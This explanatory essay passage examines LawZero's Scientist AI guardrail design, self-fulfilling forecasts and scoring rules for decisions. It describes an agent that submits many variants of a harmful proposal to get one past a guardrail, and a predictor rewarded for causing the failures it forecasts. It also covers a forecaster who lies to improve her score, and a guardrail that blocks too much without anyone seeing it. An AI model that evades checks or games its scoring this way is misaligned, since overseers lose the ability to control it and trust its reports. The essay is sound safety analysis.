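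The safety case also assumes that the prior and the data were not chosen to steer the predictor toward harm, and that the guardrail is adequate over a whole series of answers, which even using the exact posterior would not guarantee. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and each answer adds just under that amount to the log-odds of harm. If the effects add up, 1,000 answers add nearly 10, which would raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget but leave the details to later work.

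There is also a simpler result for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough training, the predictor approaches the posterior, so using it with a guardrail becomes as safe as using the posterior itself with one. This still requires an adequate guardrail, and it offers no protection against a dangerous predictor that appears before training has gone far enough.

Neither result covers every way the system could do harm. The paper excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and hazards that the data do not reveal. For example, if no record suggests that a new chemical is toxic, the posterior will assign it a low risk, and a predictor that matches the posterior will count as safe. The paper also leaves out attacks through deceptive questions, interactions between several predictors, and the safety of agents built around the predictor.

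That last exclusion matters for LawZero's plan to check other AI systems. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 1,000, and an agent can submit 1,000 different versions of a harmful proposal. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through. Even a perfectly honest predictor could fail this way, because the agent is the one searching for a version that passes.

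### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published a design and a safety argument but no test of a trained Scientist AI predictor. LawZero's research page includes an overview of the design and a study of whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activity. The paper specifies what the software that separates claims from facts must achieve but does not supply a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team proposes experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

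The results for SafePred and JANUS show that forecasts can help block harmful actions, but those systems were not trained the way LawZero proposes. More evidence may come soon. LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany in September, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

No one has measured how much the restrictions would reduce performance, which is the main issue in Branwen's reply. Bengio and colleagues answer that the outer code can search databases, run programs and gather information, then pass the results to the predictor. A learned part of the system could choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewarded better estimates and not effects on the world. This would give the system some of an agent's advantage in learning.

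A separate predictor would not recover all of an agent's advantage. A rival company could let its model try things, see what worked and train on the results, which Bengio and colleagues rule out for their predictor. The benchmark studies suggest that separation reduces performance only slightly when forecasts are good, but both methods had the same data in those studies, and Branwen argues partly that an agent would collect better data. Bengio and colleagues expect their predictor to keep the abilities of a language model trained on the same text, but acknowledge that they haven't tested this.

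### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a predictor with no goals can affect the world when people read its forecasts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if the published forecast is below 50%. At 50% or above, depositors panic and the chance becomes 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate.

The 10% and 90% forecasts also score equally well. If an event has probability p and the forecast is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 in both cases. Over many such banks, either forecast would be perfectly calibrated, but publishing 90% would cause nine times as many failures as publishing 10%. Since accuracy is no reason to prefer either number, choosing which to publish is a decision.

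The problem would be worse if panic made failure 95% likely. A forecast of 95% would have an expected squared error of 0.0475, about half that of the 10% forecast. Training a system on its live scores would then reward it for announcing failures, because banks in a panic are easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor should treat publication as an action and forecast its effects. For each number q that the system might publish, the predictor estimates the chance of failure if it does. The outer code then looks for a number that remains correct after publication:

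$$q = Q(\text{failure} \mid \text{do}(\text{publish } q))$$

The term "do" marks an action the system takes rather than a fact it observes. In the bank example, the code finds two solutions, 10% and 90%. It must choose between them by explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm, so it publishes 10%.

The decision is now in code that people can inspect, but the published number no longer gives an overseer all the information they need. Someone who sees only 10% would not know that one bad headline could make the bank fail. The code should therefore give the overseer both solutions and the reason for its choice, even if it publishes only one.

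Sometimes no published forecast can match the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose people use electricity as usual when the forecast chance of a power cut is below 50%, which makes the actual chance 90%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they use less, and the actual chance is 10%. The table shows how far several forecasts would be from the resulting probability.

| Published forecast | Chance of bank failure | Gap | Chance of power cut | Gap |
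|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 points | 90% | 80 points |
| 49% | 10% | 39 points | 90% | 41 points |
| 50% | 90% | 40 points | 10% | 40 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0 points | 10% | 80 points |

When no forecast is consistent, Bengio and colleagues allow the code to publish one that approximately minimizes the gap between the forecast and the resulting probability. Here the best forecast by that measure is 50%, which is still wrong by 40 points. A forecast of 49% has almost the same gap but makes a power cut nine times as likely, and an approximate rule could easily pick it. It would be more useful to tell the grid operator that the chance of a power cut is 10% with a warning and 90% without one.

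The paper also gives a mathematical test of whether training favors some outcomes over others. The test swaps future events that were equally likely in advance and requires training to treat the swapped version the same way. In the bank example, suppose that every published forecast is equally likely beforehand. Failure and survival are then symmetric, so a predictor that respects the symmetry must give a 50% chance of failure when the question doesn't specify what the system will publish, and it can't favor either outcome.

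But if panic makes failure 95% likely, the overall probability is 52.5% for failure and 47.5% for survival. Because these probabilities differ, the test doesn't allow the swap, and this protection is lost. Real outcomes are rarely symmetric enough for it to apply.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar limit in an example where a marker moves one step left or right at a time. Any published probability of a step to the right between 25% and 75% comes true, so a predictor could move the marker toward a target while forecasting accurately. A predictor that respects the symmetry between left and right cannot steer the marker toward a point on the right from both sides, because it would have to pull equally toward the matching point on the left. But it could still pull the marker toward the center, or push it away from the center on either side. They note the first exception and say that the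 strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they do not analyze.

The requirement also applies to training, but a trained predictor can still break the symmetry through ordinary errors. A simpler rule, that no live result may influence training or the choice of predictor, gives stronger protection.

This rule conflicts with one of the main uses of a separate forecast, which is to let an overseer score it against events and replace a predictor that does badly. If she compared two predictors on banks where panic makes failure 95% likely, the one that announced failures would score better, and keeping it would reward a predictor for causing the events it forecast. She could avoid this by scoring forecasts that nobody published or acted on, or by using questions that forecasts can't affect, such as tomorrow's rainfall.

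### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

A forecast can also affect events through a decision rule. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a medical prediction model can harm patients after a hospital starts using it and still appear to work well.

Suppose a hospital has always treated two equally large groups of cancer patients. One-year survival is 40% for patients with fast-growing tumors and 70% for those with slow-growing ones. Without treatment, survival in the first group would fall to 10%. The hospital introduces a model that correctly forecasts 40% and 70%, then stops treating patients with a forecast below 50% because it considers treatment futile for them.

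| Group | Forecast | Survival before the model | Survival after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumors | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Slow-growing tumors | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Many more patients now die, but the model scores better on a common measure called discrimination. This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination rises from 0.65 to 0.81 because the model gave the untreated group lower forecasts and that group now does much worse.

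A calibration check would show that something had changed, since only 10% of patients with a 40% survival forecast survive. But if engineers retrained the model on the new records, it would forecast 10% and pass the check. The new forecast would also appear to confirm that treating these patients is futile.

Poor calibration isn't a reliable sign of harm either. If doctors give extra care because of a model's forecasts, and more patients survive than the model predicted, the forecasts are wrong because they helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes.

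An overseer therefore has to check what happens to patients as well as how accurate the forecasts are. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions should treat introducing a prediction system as a policy change and measure its effects. It cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, where advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. By contrast, an observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested little or no effect. Both programs used predictions, so the difference may come from what staff did with them.

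### Scoring a forecast for an action nobody took

The hospital made its mistake because it had the wrong kind of forecast. The model predicted survival under the hospital's usual practice, which was to treat everyone. To decide whom to treat, doctors needed two forecasts for each group, one with treatment and one without. For fast-growing tumors, these would have been 40% survival with treatment and 10% without, making the benefit obvious.

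To make such forecasts, the predictor has to estimate what would happen to the same patients under each choice. Comparing treated and untreated patients in the records isn't enough. If doctors had mostly treated the sickest patients, survival might be lower among those who received treatment even though it helped them. Scientist AI uses this kind of forecast when it compares releasing an answer with withholding it.

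As with SAHELI's calls, though, an overseer can check only one of the two forecasts for any patient. Suppose the model had wrongly predicted 5% survival with treatment and correctly predicted 10% without. The hospital would never treat these patients, so every forecast it could check would be accurate and it would never discover the error.

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, showed that a forecaster who is paid for accuracy can have a reason to lie when her forecasts determine which action is taken. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 10%. A hospital chooses the treatment with the higher forecast and pays an expert more when the squared error of her forecast for that treatment is lower. If she is honest, the hospital chooses A, and her expected error is 0.25. If she says that A works for only 5%, the hospital chooses B, and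 her expected error drops to 0.09. Her forecast for B is perfectly calibrated, and nobody finds out that she lied about A because the hospital never uses it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats success and failure alike can fix this problem when the hospital always picks the higher forecast. They found a rule that works for a single expert by scoring success and failure differently. But in a market where several traders update the forecasts in turn, a trader can always gain by exploiting the way the hospital chooses.

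Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, solved the problem by adding chance to the decision. The hospital usually picks the treatment with the higher forecast but gives every treatment some chance of selection. It then divides the score for the chosen treatment by the probability of choosing it. If Sₐ is the expected error for treatment a and πₐ is the probability of choosing a, the expected total is

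$$\sum_a \pi_a \cdot \frac{S_a}{\pi_a} = \sum_a S_a$$

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing which treatment the hospital favors. Honest forecasts have an expected total error of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If she says 5% for A, her expected error on A rises to about 0.45 and the total to about 0.54.

The risk falls on the patients who get the treatment that looks worse. If the hospital chooses it for one patient in 20, it must multiply the score for that patient by 20. Choosing it for one in 1,000 gives fewer patients that treatment, but each of their scores must be multiplied by 1,000, so a single lucky or unlucky patient can dominate the record.

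Scientist AI's training is meant to remove the expert's motive, since its predictor is not rewarded for accuracy in deployment. The predictor is still hard for an overseer to check. When the guardrail blocks an action because it forecasts a disaster, nobody sees whether the disaster would have happened, and allowing a random sample of such actions in order to find out would be reckless. A guardrail could therefore block far too many actions without any errors appearing in its record.

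Engineers can check forecasts about some digital actions more safely. For example, they can run a blocked software patch in an isolated copy of the system, as Zhao and colleagues did with their agents' proposed actions, and compare the result with the forecast. An overseer would have to rely on similar past cases for actions that work by influencing people, such as publishing a forecast about a bank, because engineers can't copy the depositors who would read it.
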